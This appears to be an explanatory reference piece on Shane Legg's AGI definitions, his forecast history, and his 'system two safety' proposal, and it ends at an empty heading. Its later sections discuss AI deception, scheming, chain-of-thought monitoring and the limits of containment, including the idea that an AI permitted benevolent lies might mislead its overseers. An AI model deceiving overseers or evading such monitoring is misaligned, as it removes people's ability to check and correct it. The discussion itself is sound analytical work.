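# Shane Legg on AGI definitions and timelines on Google DeepMind: The Podcast

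## What does Shane Legg mean by AGI?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with the broad range of cognitive abilities that people have. Writers disagree about what an AI must be able to do to qualify. Shane Legg, who suggested the term, worked on the theory of machine intelligence and co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, where Legg is Chief AGI Scientist.

The company also has a podcast, which it launched in 2019, according to *DeepMind: The Podcast returns for Season 2* (Fildes, Yousif and colleagues, 2022). Professor Hannah Fry presents it and interviews Legg. The credits of Google DeepMind's *The Podcast* list the company as commissioner, so Legg's employer pays for the programme. DeepMind's *The road to AGI* (2022), released on 15 February, combines an interview with Legg and a long discussion of whether trial-and-error learning could lead to AGI. In Google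 DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), released on 11 December, Legg has 48 minutes to discuss definitions, timelines, safety and society.

In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book on broadly capable AI "in 2002 or so" and asking friends for a title less controversial than "Real AI". Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which has Legg as last author, gives the date as 2001. Goertzel and Legg learned only years later that Mark Gubrud had used the same words in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security. Legg meant the term as the name of a field, the old project of building thinking machines that could do many different things. Then people online began asking when AGI would arrive, and the term came to mean a kind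 of machine, which needs a definition. Legg told Fry that not supplying one was perhaps a mistake.

### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

Legg's lowest bar for AGI is minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". A lower bar would include systems that still fail at ordinary tasks, such as judging which of two cars in a photograph is actually bigger when one is further away. A much higher bar would exclude many people, even though we already consider people generally intelligent.

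AGI as Legg defines it does not require genius. The typical person is not a Mozart or an Einstein, so an AI could qualify without finding the successor to quantum theory. Legg does not think its arrival would necessarily revolutionise the world, but he considers it a historical moment, the point at which machines belong in a similar category to humans.

Full AGI, which Legg expects some years after minimal AGI, covers everything that human cognition can achieve, including new physics, great symphonies and great literature. Legg separates the two because engineers might reproduce ordinary thinking and still lack whatever algorithms produce extraordinary thinking. Only an AI that spans the whole range would show that they had fully reached human level.

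The level beyond that is artificial superintelligence, or ASI. Legg describes it only roughly, as a system with the generality of an AGI whose abilities somehow go far beyond what humans can reach. He has tried several times to write a precise definition and found significant problems with each.

### A test in two stages

Legg has a procedure for testing whether an AI is a minimal AGI. It starts with a large battery of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, on which researchers know how people typically perform. The AI must reach that standard on every task. If it misses any, it can't do something cognitive that people can typically do, so by definition it is not a minimal AGI.

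A battery of tests contains only what its designers thought of, and developers can train towards it. So a system that passes goes on to an adversarial stage, where a team spends a month or two, possibly longer, looking for an ordinary cognitive task it can't do. The team can look inside the system and do whatever they like to it. If they find no such task after months of effort, Legg would accept that AGI has arrived for most practical purposes.

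Suppose a system passes the first stage by matching typical people on 5,000 tasks, none longer than an afternoon. It reads diagrams, follows the plot of a film and picks up an invented card game after ten minutes' explanation. The adversarial team examines how it works and notices that it keeps nothing between sessions except a short summary it writes for itself. So they set it to work for three weeks in a mock parts warehouse with a home-made labelling scheme, where a supervisor corrects its mistakes each day, and they put forty human recruits through the same three weeks. By the end, nearly all the recruits have absorbed the corrections, including some that nobody stated as a rule. The system fails this second stage because it still makes the errors it made on the second day, since its summaries recorded the rules but not the specific cases.

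The recruits' results matter as much as the machine's. If half of the recruits had also muddled the labels, the team would have found a hard task but proved nothing about AGI. One good counterexample is enough to show that a system isn't AGI, but how convincing it is to find none depends on how capable the team is.

### The Levels of AGI

Legg's bars for AGI are related to a framework he published with seven co-authors. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI or something close to it and proposes a grid with two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. On the generality axis, a narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

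| Level | Performance needed | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 | Nearest bar in the 2025 interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework through a website | none |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini | below minimal AGI |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none | minimal AGI |
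| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none | between minimal and full AGI |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none | just short of full AGI |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none | ASI |

A general system earns a level by reaching that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, so it can perform some tasks above its overall rating. The chatbots of September 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but did most other tasks at the Emerging level, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging.

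Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people decide whether to use them. A laboratory could build a very capable AGI and still keep it as a consultant that acts only when somebody calls on it. Morris and colleagues expect full autonomy to become workable around the level of Exceptional AGI or ASI, and list misalignment and concentrated power among its risks. Minimal AGI doesn't have to act alone, even though Legg calls it an "artificial agent", because neither stage of the test measures independence.

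Morris and colleagues say that Competent AGI is the level that best matches Legg's older definition, which is close to minimal AGI, but the match is loose. Their percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so only people fluent and literate in English count when the task is writing English. A system that claimed competence at reading chest X-rays would have to equal the median person trained to read them, whereas minimal AGI does not require this skill because most people lack it. The 2023 standard is therefore higher for specialist work, but it is lower for ordinary work because Competent AGI requires most tasks and Legg's test requires all of them. A system as good as the median professional in most fields, but unable to count the spokes of a wheel, could be a Competent AGI but not a minimal AGI, and the reverse could be true of a system that managed every ordinary task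 but no specialised ones.

The upper thresholds do not match either. Full AGI has no row in the grid, because the 99th percentile falls short of the top 1% of people, while Level 5 requires outperforming everyone. A system slightly better than the best human in most fields would count as ASI in the grid, but would hardly meet the "far beyond" standard of the 2025 interview.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another criticism, that the grid treats generality as all-or-nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) instead grade generality in steps, according to how many kinds of task a system masters. This would help classify a system that is expert in half of human work and useless in the rest, which fits awkwardly in the grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the link between percentiles and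 levels needs more detail, and that there is no settled procedure for changing the levels or benchmarks. The second point also applies to Legg's battery, since someone has to choose its tasks.

### The formal definition of 2007

Legg did not always measure intelligence against people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn the phrase into a formula:

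Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all such environments, and each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple ones count most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it excels in only one environment, which has little weight, and is useless elsewhere. The formula makes no reference to humans. Nobody can compute it exactly, because K can only be approximated. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the justification for the weights, which is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. The 2025 bars lack this formula's universality, but they rely on tests that somebody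 could run.

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues including Legg and Hutter (2026), takes from the formula the idea that intelligence is a continuum, on which rough markers are enough. It uses "AGI" for a system at median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. For example, if tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, an ASI would reliably beat them, and perhaps work ten times faster. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with unlimited technology they could first build an ASI and then give it the problem. This is a more definite answer than Legg gave Fry six months earlier, although nobody could run such a test.

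### Exams, kitchens and money

Fry asked Legg about several rival tests. One was a checklist of tasks, or an exam such as Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions across the humanities and natural sciences. Legg answered that a system might do everything on the list and still fail at something almost anybody can do. The adversarial stage is meant to catch such failures.

Another test would put an AI trained as a chef into a kitchen it had never seen. Legg did not address this test specifically, beyond his general complaint about fixed sets of tasks, but Morris and colleagues had dealt with a version of it in 2023. Cooking needs a robot body, and they say physical skill adds to a system's generality but isn't required for AGI. They allow that a system might need a body to acquire the knowledge for some cognitive tasks, in which case the kitchen test would still be relevant.

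Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed the challenge of turning $100,000 into a million. Legg thought it was too hard in one way, because many people could not do it, and too easy in another, because a trading algorithm might do it and be capable of nothing else. Morris and colleagues also worry that the challenge is too narrow, and they add that an AI aimed only at profit could cause harm in pursuing it. They also see merit, which Legg did not mention, in its use of a long, messy real-world task of a kind that most benchmarks leave out.

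Legg says some people define AGI by its economic effects because, when it seemed decades away, they thought of it mainly as something that would transform society. OpenAI's charter, for example, speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues grant that this definition offers a way to measure progress. But it leaves out abilities without a clear price, and it seems to require that somebody deploy the system, which law or custom may delay long after the ability exists. They place it nearest to Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent. A finance ministry might still reasonably prefer this definition, since Legg himself says minimal AGI could arrive without transforming the economy. Legg often finds that people with very different timelines expect much the same events but mean different things by AGI.

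### One failure, and who counts as typical

One of two weak points in Legg's own definition is the rule that a single failure disqualifies a system. If a test had 1,000 tasks, each of which 99 per cent of adults can do, and success on one task were unrelated to success on another, only about one adult in 23,000 would pass them all. Abilities do go together, so the real figure would be higher, but most people would still fail at least one task. A test meant to capture what is typical would then exclude nearly everyone, which is the fault Legg finds in higher bars. The rule could also exclude an AI system that can do advanced mathematics. Genewein and colleagues cite AI runs that constructed a blow-up proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A system capable of that would still fall short of minimal AGI if it could not learn the routines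 of a new job.

Morris and colleagues anticipated this difficulty and expected the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, because individual humans are inconsistent too. In the interview, Legg gives a milder definition that would also work, in which an AI reaches minimal AGI when it no longer fails in ways that would surprise us in a person. It seems fair to disqualify a system that fails a task every time the testers repeat it, however good it is at mathematics, because that would surprise us in a person, while an occasional slip would not.

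The other weak point is the word "typical", and Legg has since proposed something more exact. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give an AI many tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that they could not have appeared in its training data. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. The resulting profile would show what share of the sample the AI outperforms on each faculty. An AI above the median on all ten looks like minimal AGI, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten comes near full AGI. But Burnell and colleagues warn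 that no sample captures the whole human range, and they do not call either profile AGI.

"Typical" now has a number, but it depends on whom the testers recruit. Leaving out adults who never finished secondary school probably raises the bar. The stated reason for excluding them is that real-world tasks draw on knowledge that formal education develops. Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is also much better than typical. If the faculties were independent, one person in 1,024 would manage it, and even with the correlations found in real people, only a minority would.

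The profile also softens the single-failure rule, since a missed task only lowers the score for the faculty it tests. An average can therefore hide the odd, total failures that Legg's adversarial team would look for, and the protocol has independent auditors but no such team. Having a team search for those failures after the profile is complete would fix this. In March 2026, however, even the profile could not be completed, because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition were largely missing. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public competition to design some of them.

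Legg has put forward or co-signed three standards for AGI within about six months: the ability to do every ordinary task in December 2025, a profile across ten faculties in March 2026, and median performance on "most" cognitive tasks in June. A system could meet the June standard well before the December one, so a forecast for AGI depends on which standard is used.

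## How has Legg's 2028 forecast held up since 2009?

Near the end of Google DeepMind's 2025 episode, Fry told Legg that he had been "incredibly consistent" in giving AGI a 50-50 chance by 2028. Legg agreed and said that anyone could check this on his blog from 2009. His dates have stayed within a few years of 2028 since 2009, but what he forecasts has changed, and he has become more confident as 2028 has approached.

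### Where the date came from

In a 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how he had arrived at the forecast. Around 2001 he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which persuaded him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make it more valuable to find algorithms that could use more of both, and that better algorithms would in turn justify spending more on both. Legg extended the trends and concluded that during the 2020s developers could start training models on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. He expected big advances to begin then and eventually lead to AGI.

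Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years, in calculations per second, and expected the trend to reach about 10^18 by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. A desktop computer with two high-end graphics cards could already do about 10^13. He concluded that computing power would probably no longer limit AGI, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More computing power would help with that too, because they could search faster and use less efficient algorithms.

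Legg looked to the brain for hints about the algorithms. Leading researchers told him they already had a good idea of how it learns from reward. The cortex was much harder to understand, and he doubted neuroscientists would explain it in time to be useful. He guessed that machine-learning researchers would build something to fill its role within ten years, and he listed several candidate methods.

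The hardware forecast was about two years early. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest computer of 2020, reached roughly 0.4 × 10^18 operations per second, and the first machine passed 10^18 on the same benchmark in 2022. Legg was right to favor machine learning over neuroscience as the source of algorithms, but his list did not include the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. By 2023 he thought developers had reached the first step he had predicted, which was training models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

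### The record

| Date | What Legg was forecasting | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | "roughly human level AGI" | mode about 2025, expected value 2028, 90% credible region 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011, emailed questionnaire | human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| 31 December 2011 | human-level AGI | log-normal curve, mode 2025, mean 2028 |
| February 2022 | AGI | about 50-50 "around 2030-ish" |
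| 2023 | AGI that does what people can typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | full AGI | three to six years after minimal AGI |
| September 2026 | minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| 25 November 2026 | minimal AGI | over 50%, then 65%, before 2028 |

The mode is the most likely year. The expected value, or mean, is the average of the possible years, weighted by their probability. A log-normal curve has a long tail of late dates, which makes the mean later than the mode.

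In his 2009 post, Legg gave 2028 as the mean of his forecast, not the median, the year by which he saw a 50% chance of AGI. He said the probability he assigned to the 2030s had pulled the mean up from 2025, so the median was probably a little before 2028. He first gave a 50% chance by 2028 in the 2011 questionnaire. In the 2022 podcast episode, *The road to AGI*, he said he had "always felt" that the 50% point was around 2030, and a year later he returned to 2028.

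Legg's view of how late AGI might come has changed much more. When he gave 90% to the years from 2018 to 2036, Carl Shulman objected in the comments that people with similar knowledge would not agree on so narrow a range, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. Legg replied that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together. The few he had asked gave similar estimates, though he admitted they were probably a biased selection. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, but he did not expect Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, to help much with AGI. In the 2011 questionnaire, Legg did not reach 90% until 2050. In 2022 he said that if AGI did not come within a decade, it might take three decades.

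The deadline is also ambiguous, because "by 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The November 2026 wording, "before 2028", sets the earlier deadline.

The biggest uncertainty is what Legg meant by "human level" in 2009, which he called "a rather vague term" in 2011. If he meant what he now calls minimal AGI, his date has stayed at 2028 for 17 years. If he meant something closer to full AGI, his date is now three to six years later, between 2031 and 2034.

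It is too early to judge Legg's main forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and one miss would not refute those odds. Legg told Patel that he would not be surprised if AGI had not arrived by then, because research often runs into unexpected problems. In a smaller prediction, made in December 2011, he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. No single system did all of that by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, one model that handled text, images, video games and robot actions, came close in 2022.

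### Why repeating 50% was a change

In December 2025, Legg still gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. Because it had not arrived and less time remained, keeping the same odds meant he had become more optimistic. His 2011 curve makes it possible to estimate by how much. This estimate is the reference's own, not Legg's.

Count the years from the start of 2012, the day after he published the curve. The mode is then 13 years and the mean is 16. A log-normal curve has two parameters, μ and σ, which fix both numbers:

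mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 13

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 16

Dividing the second equation by the first gives e^(1.5σ²) = 16/13, so σ is about 0.37. The median, e^μ, is about 14.9 years, which falls near the end of 2026.

On the curve, the probability that AGI arrives is 43.1% before the start of 2026, 57.4% before the start of 2028 and 63.6% before the end of 2028. AGI had not arrived by the start of 2026, so the first 43.1% is ruled out and the later probabilities are rescaled to the remaining 56.9%. The chance of arrival before 2028 is then (57.4 − 43.1) / 56.9, or about 25%, and the chance by the end of 2028 is about 36%.

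So when Legg repeated 50% in December 2025, his estimate was well above his old curve on either reading of the deadline. The gap had grown by 25 November 2026, when the curve would have implied only about a 15% chance of AGI arriving before 2028 and Legg said 65%.

These figures depend on the starting point. If the count begins in 2000, around when Legg first formed his view, the same mode and mean produce a flatter curve, and the chances at the start of 2026 fall to about 19% and 28%. Either way, his 50% is an upward revision. It was fair for him to revise it after seeing fourteen years of progress since 2011. Part of the rise may also be because minimal AGI is a lower bar than the one he had in mind in 2011.

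### The gaps Legg named in 2025

In December 2025 Legg described AI as uneven. It spoke more languages than any person, but it was poor at continual learning and visual reasoning, and worse than people at many other ordinary tasks. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing these weaknesses within a few years, and he expected different problems to need different remedies.

**Continual learning** means acquiring new skills and knowledge over a long period of use, as people do in a new job. Legg explained the difficulty to Patel in 2023. A language model has a context window, the text it is processing, which resembles a person's working memory. It also has weights, the numbers that training adjusts slowly, which resemble long-term knowledge in the cortex. People also have episodic memory, which falls between the two and lets them hear a name once and remember it the next day. Learning single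 facts quickly and learning general patterns slowly are different problems, so Legg expected the solution to require a new architecture as well as larger models. By 2025 he had a more definite remedy in mind, in which the system would store new information where it could retrieve it and developers would gradually train that information back into the model.

This gap remained in late November 2026. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that models still lack basic learning capabilities and that this makes them less productive at work. He called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs. His view carries some weight because he gave it while defending a forecast of superintelligence by 2030.

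Legg expected much of the improvement in **visual reasoning** to come from data. If developers collect examples that require a model to compare objects in a scene or count the lines in a diagram, the model learns to do it. The evidence on how far this has worked is indirect. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, in 2027. This suggests that it could not do so in November 2026. Legg named a similar milestone in 2011, when he said we would be "getting close" to human-level AI once a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceived and apply its understanding of one game to another. But games also require planning and memory, so a model may lose a game even if its visual reasoning is good.

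The **long tail of ordinary tasks** has no single remedy, and it remained in September 2026, when Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that in their launch essay the three directors acknowledge that AI can't yet do some simple things, and write that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon." They also concede that the technology lacks consistency and creativity, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*. Minimal AGI needs consistency, but only full AGI needs the more exceptional kinds of creativity. The directors are building the technology themselves, and they did not attach a measurement to "soon."

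### Had AGI already arrived?

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived, citing Astra's abilities. Legg told the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that such announcements were premature, and he kept his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

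Legg also disputed that Astra was AGI by OpenAI's own standard, which is the ability to do most economically valuable work. In his view, Astra could do some impressive things but not most of that work. Legg, who had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it came, said in 2026 that it had not come yet.

### Other people's forecasts

Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, now gives almost the same date. He said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive by 2028 or 2029, as 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports. He had long said five to ten years, and at the start of 2026 he said three to five, according to 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026). But his test for AGI is much harder than Legg's. It requires an AI that knows only the science available before 1901 to work out Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity, without help.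 Legg's minimal AGI would not have to pass this test, because most people could not. His full AGI would, but in 2025 he expected it several years after minimal AGI, so Hassabis is the more optimistic of the two.

Patel's forecast sounds more extreme than Legg's partly because they define superintelligence differently. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly come as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have put it at least most of a decade away. By superintelligence, he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Legg reserves the word for systems far beyond human ability and would probably call Patel's version something close to full AGI. On that reading, Patel's 2030 is only slightly earlier than the 2031 to 2034 that Legg's 2025 figures imply.

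Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, twelve years after Legg's date for minimal AGI. Both forecasts could be right, because minimal AGI doesn't require a robot body and could exist for years before machines did all the work that people do.

Erdil's real disagreement with others is over whether AI will rapidly speed up its own development. Some researchers expect a feedback loop in which better AI makes AI research more efficient, even with the same computers, and so produces still better AI. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, said in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government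 within a year. These forecasters disagree about what will happen, so a shared definition of AGI would not settle their differences.

### The case for a later date

A sceptic can accept AI's achievements in mathematics and still doubt that minimal AGI will arrive before 2028. AI has advanced fastest where answers are easy to check, as with proofs. But minimal AGI must be able to do every ordinary task, so its date depends on the last ability to be developed, which may be continual learning. More spending may not produce that ability quickly. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* argues that the vast majority of the money goes on scaling up existing kinds of model, and very little on the new science Hassabis considers necessary.

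Patel replies that AI research is itself a field where answers are easy to check. A laboratory can find out by experiment whether a new method trains a better model, without needing a deep theory. AI could therefore help to discover the missing learning methods. Patel cites METR, an independent evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI. Kokotajlo likewise expects weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data to disappear once AI research is fully automated.

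Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that the loop would continue for long on a fixed supply of computing power and data. Legg's forecast doesn't depend on this, because in 2025 he expected ordinary research to close the gaps over several years. His 65% is harder to defend on that basis, since it left only thirteen months to solve continual learning and address the long tail. Faster research makes this more plausible, but METR measured the speed-up on well-scoped tasks, the kind that AI already does best.

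## How would Legg make a very capable AI safe and ethical?

Legg expects AI to go far beyond human intelligence, and he doubts that anyone will be able to stop it. If he is right, people can't stay safe by outwitting such a system or containing it, so it would have to make good decisions by itself. He mainly proposes that the AI reason through the ethics of its choices in writing, so that people can check the reasoning.

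### Why Legg expects machines to pass us

In the 2025 episode, Fry asked whether an AGI could reach a scientific understanding that humans never had. Legg said yes, citing the physical differences between a brain and a data centre.

| | Human brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | about 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | about 1 million |
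| Signal frequency | 100 to 200 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | the speed of light | 10 million |

The figures are rough. Light in optical fibre, for instance, travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, but this difference hardly matters when the gap is ten-million-fold. Legg concluded that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. Cranes already lift more than any person can, and he expects machines to surpass people in reasoning too.

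The comparison shows that machines are free of the brain's physical limits, but not that anyone knows how to turn the extra power and speed into intelligence. Companies already ran data centres of about this size in 2025, and according to Legg, no AI was yet a minimal AGI. Some problems also grow too fast for better hardware to help much. If every extra step in a plan multiplies the possibilities by ten, a machine ten million times as fast as a person can search only seven steps further by brute force. Legg himself said in the 2011 questionnaire that even ideal algorithms might gain less and less from more computing power, and he told Fry that a superintelligence might not be much better than people at some things.

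Legg said that if global competition makes it impossible to halt the development of superintelligence, we need to think hard about how to make it "super ethical". Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agree that human ability is not an upper limit for AI but want to prevent superintelligence altogether. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to pursue the wrong goals and drive humanity extinct, and they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert this. So the two sides differ partly over whether governments could coordinate, though Legg mentioned competition only in passing and did not argue that they would fail to.

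In 2023 Legg told Patel that trying to contain or limit a really capable system was "probably not a winning strategy", and that developers had to make it ethical from the start.

### System two safety

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast, instinctive thinking (system one) from slow, deliberate thinking (system two). Legg says that neither a person nor an AI should rely on gut instinct when facing a hard moral choice. Under what he calls system two safety, the AI describes the situation, lists its possible actions and predicts the consequences of each. It weighs them against the ethical norms that people have given it before acting. People read its reasoning to check that it is sound. Researchers usually call this chain-of-thought monitoring, after the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before it answers.

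Legg gives the example of a lie that saves a life. Suppose an AI answers the intercom at a house where a woman is hiding from a violent former partner, and he asks whether she is there. The truth would put her in danger, and refusing to answer might give her away. A rule against all lying would forbid the AI to say that she has left, but an AI that weighs honesty against her life would say it. If the caller was really her brother bringing medicine, a person reading the AI's reasoning afterwards could see that it had reasoned well from a wrong assumption about who he was.

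Legg contrasted this with the usual training methods in 2023. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. Constitutional AI replaces many of the human ratings with ratings by an AI, based on written principles. In Legg's view, both methods help by improving the model's first instinct, but they correct it only at scattered points in a vast range of possible situations. He compared them to training yourself out of a bad habit. A model that reasons should cope better with situations it wasn't trained for, provided it has a good understanding of the world, people and ethics.

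Researchers have since tested a similar method, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason from written principles. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Both models had already had a lot of alignment training. The researchers trained them further on a specification, half a page to a page long, whose first principle was not to lie or deceive.

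Taken literally, that principle would forbid Legg's life-saving lie. There is a good reason to be strict, because an AI allowed to lie for a good cause might decide that it has a good cause to mislead its overseers. Developers could allow the lie to the man at the door and still forbid any lie to the people monitoring the system. But then the AI would have to follow at least one rule however persuasive it found its own argument for breaking it.

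### Could an AI be more ethical than people?

Legg thinks a very capable AI should, in principle, become more ethical than people, because it could apply its principles more consistently and reason about them at a superhuman level. He also hopes its ethics would improve as it became more intelligent. But consistency only helps if the principles are right. An AI with a mistaken view of consent would repeat the mistake in every hospital that used it, and so harm more patients than a single doctor with the same view.

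Fry doubted that a system could have human ethics without living in the world as a human. Legg replied that there is no single human ethics, since norms vary between people and cultures. He said models have already learned a lot about this variation because their training data comes from all over the world. He added that the data gives models some grounding because so much of it came from people, and that AI agents and robots will learn more from experience. This is a reasonable answer about how a system could learn what people value, but its behavior also depends on its goals. A robot that works in a care home will learn what frightens the residents, but whether it avoids frightening them depends on what it is trying to achieve.

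She also challenged him on rules that conflict. A driverless car should perhaps save as many lives as possible, but a surgeon must not kill one healthy patient to save five others. She asked how developers would make sure that the AI reasoned in the right direction. Legg answered that nobody can guarantee it, because the range of possible actions is too large for 100% reliability, and then described testing and monitoring. He did not say how the AI would learn which principle applies where.

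Legg had discussed this in more detail with Patel in 2023. He said developers should train the system to understand ethics at least as well as a very good ethicist. Society, with help from ethicists, should then decide which values the system follows. Legg called this decision "not a technical problem". He wasn't sure that an optimal ethics exists, but he was confident that people could agree on something much better than the behaviour pessimists fear.

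Patel objected that a model can understand an ethic without following it. He pointed out that a model that has read Mao's books also understands Maoist ethics, and asked what would make it act on the values people chose. Legg said that developers would specify the principles and then check that the system followed them at least as consistently as a group of human experts. Patel asked how a superhuman model would keep those values, and Legg replied that a system that based every decision on them would not act to undermine them. That is plausible once the system has the values, but when Patel asked how it would acquire them, Legg said, "Yeah, that's the challenge."

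This is the most serious objection to system two safety. A fraudster may know tax law better than an honest taxpayer, and better reasoning only makes the fraud harder to catch. Legg is right that a system can't be reliably ethical without good reasoning and a good understanding of the world, but both would be just as useful to a system with bad aims. His proposal therefore depends on people being able to tell from a system's reasoning whether its aims are bad.

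Patel also asked whether rewarding a model whenever it seemed ethical might teach it to deceive. Legg agreed that reinforcement had dangerous aspects and preferred to check the model's reasoning. He wanted people to question the model at length about ethics before release and to keep examining its decisions afterwards.

### Tests, monitoring and rollback

Legg relies on testing and safeguards as well as ethical reasoning. He told Fry that Google DeepMind runs a growing collection of tests on its models before release. Some check whether testers can trick or force a model into helping to develop a bioweapon, and others check whether it will help with hacking. The company then chooses safeguards to match the level of capability it finds, and may decide not to release the model.

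After release, the company monitors how the model behaves. If failures go beyond what it considers acceptable, Legg said, it may have to roll the model back or stop it. Monitoring and rollback work well for faults that show up early and do limited damage. They would do little about a pathogen that somebody had already made with a model's help, so the tests before release matter more for the worst risks.

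Legg defended the lack of a guarantee by comparing AI with surgery, which no honest surgeon would promise is completely safe. The comparison is fair for a single decision, but an AI makes far more decisions than a surgeon. A system that made a billion decisions a day and got one in a million seriously wrong would make a thousand serious mistakes daily. Surgical patients also agree to the risk, whereas most of the people a superintelligence could harm would have had no say.

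He doesn't think companies should handle all this alone. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) quotes him as saying that the technology "can and should be regulated", and that no single measure would make it safe.

Legg's remaining safeguard is interpretability, research that examines a model's internal workings. He wants it partly to reveal intentions, since we judge a person who hurts us on purpose differently from one who accidentally bumps into us. He also wants it to check that a system's written reasoning reflects what the system is trying to do. Ten days before the episode came out, Google DeepMind's own interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that over the previous year it had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards more practical problems. Such work may still catch particular kinds of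 deception, but the change makes it unwise to count on a complete reading of a model's intentions soon.

### How far can people trust the written reasoning?

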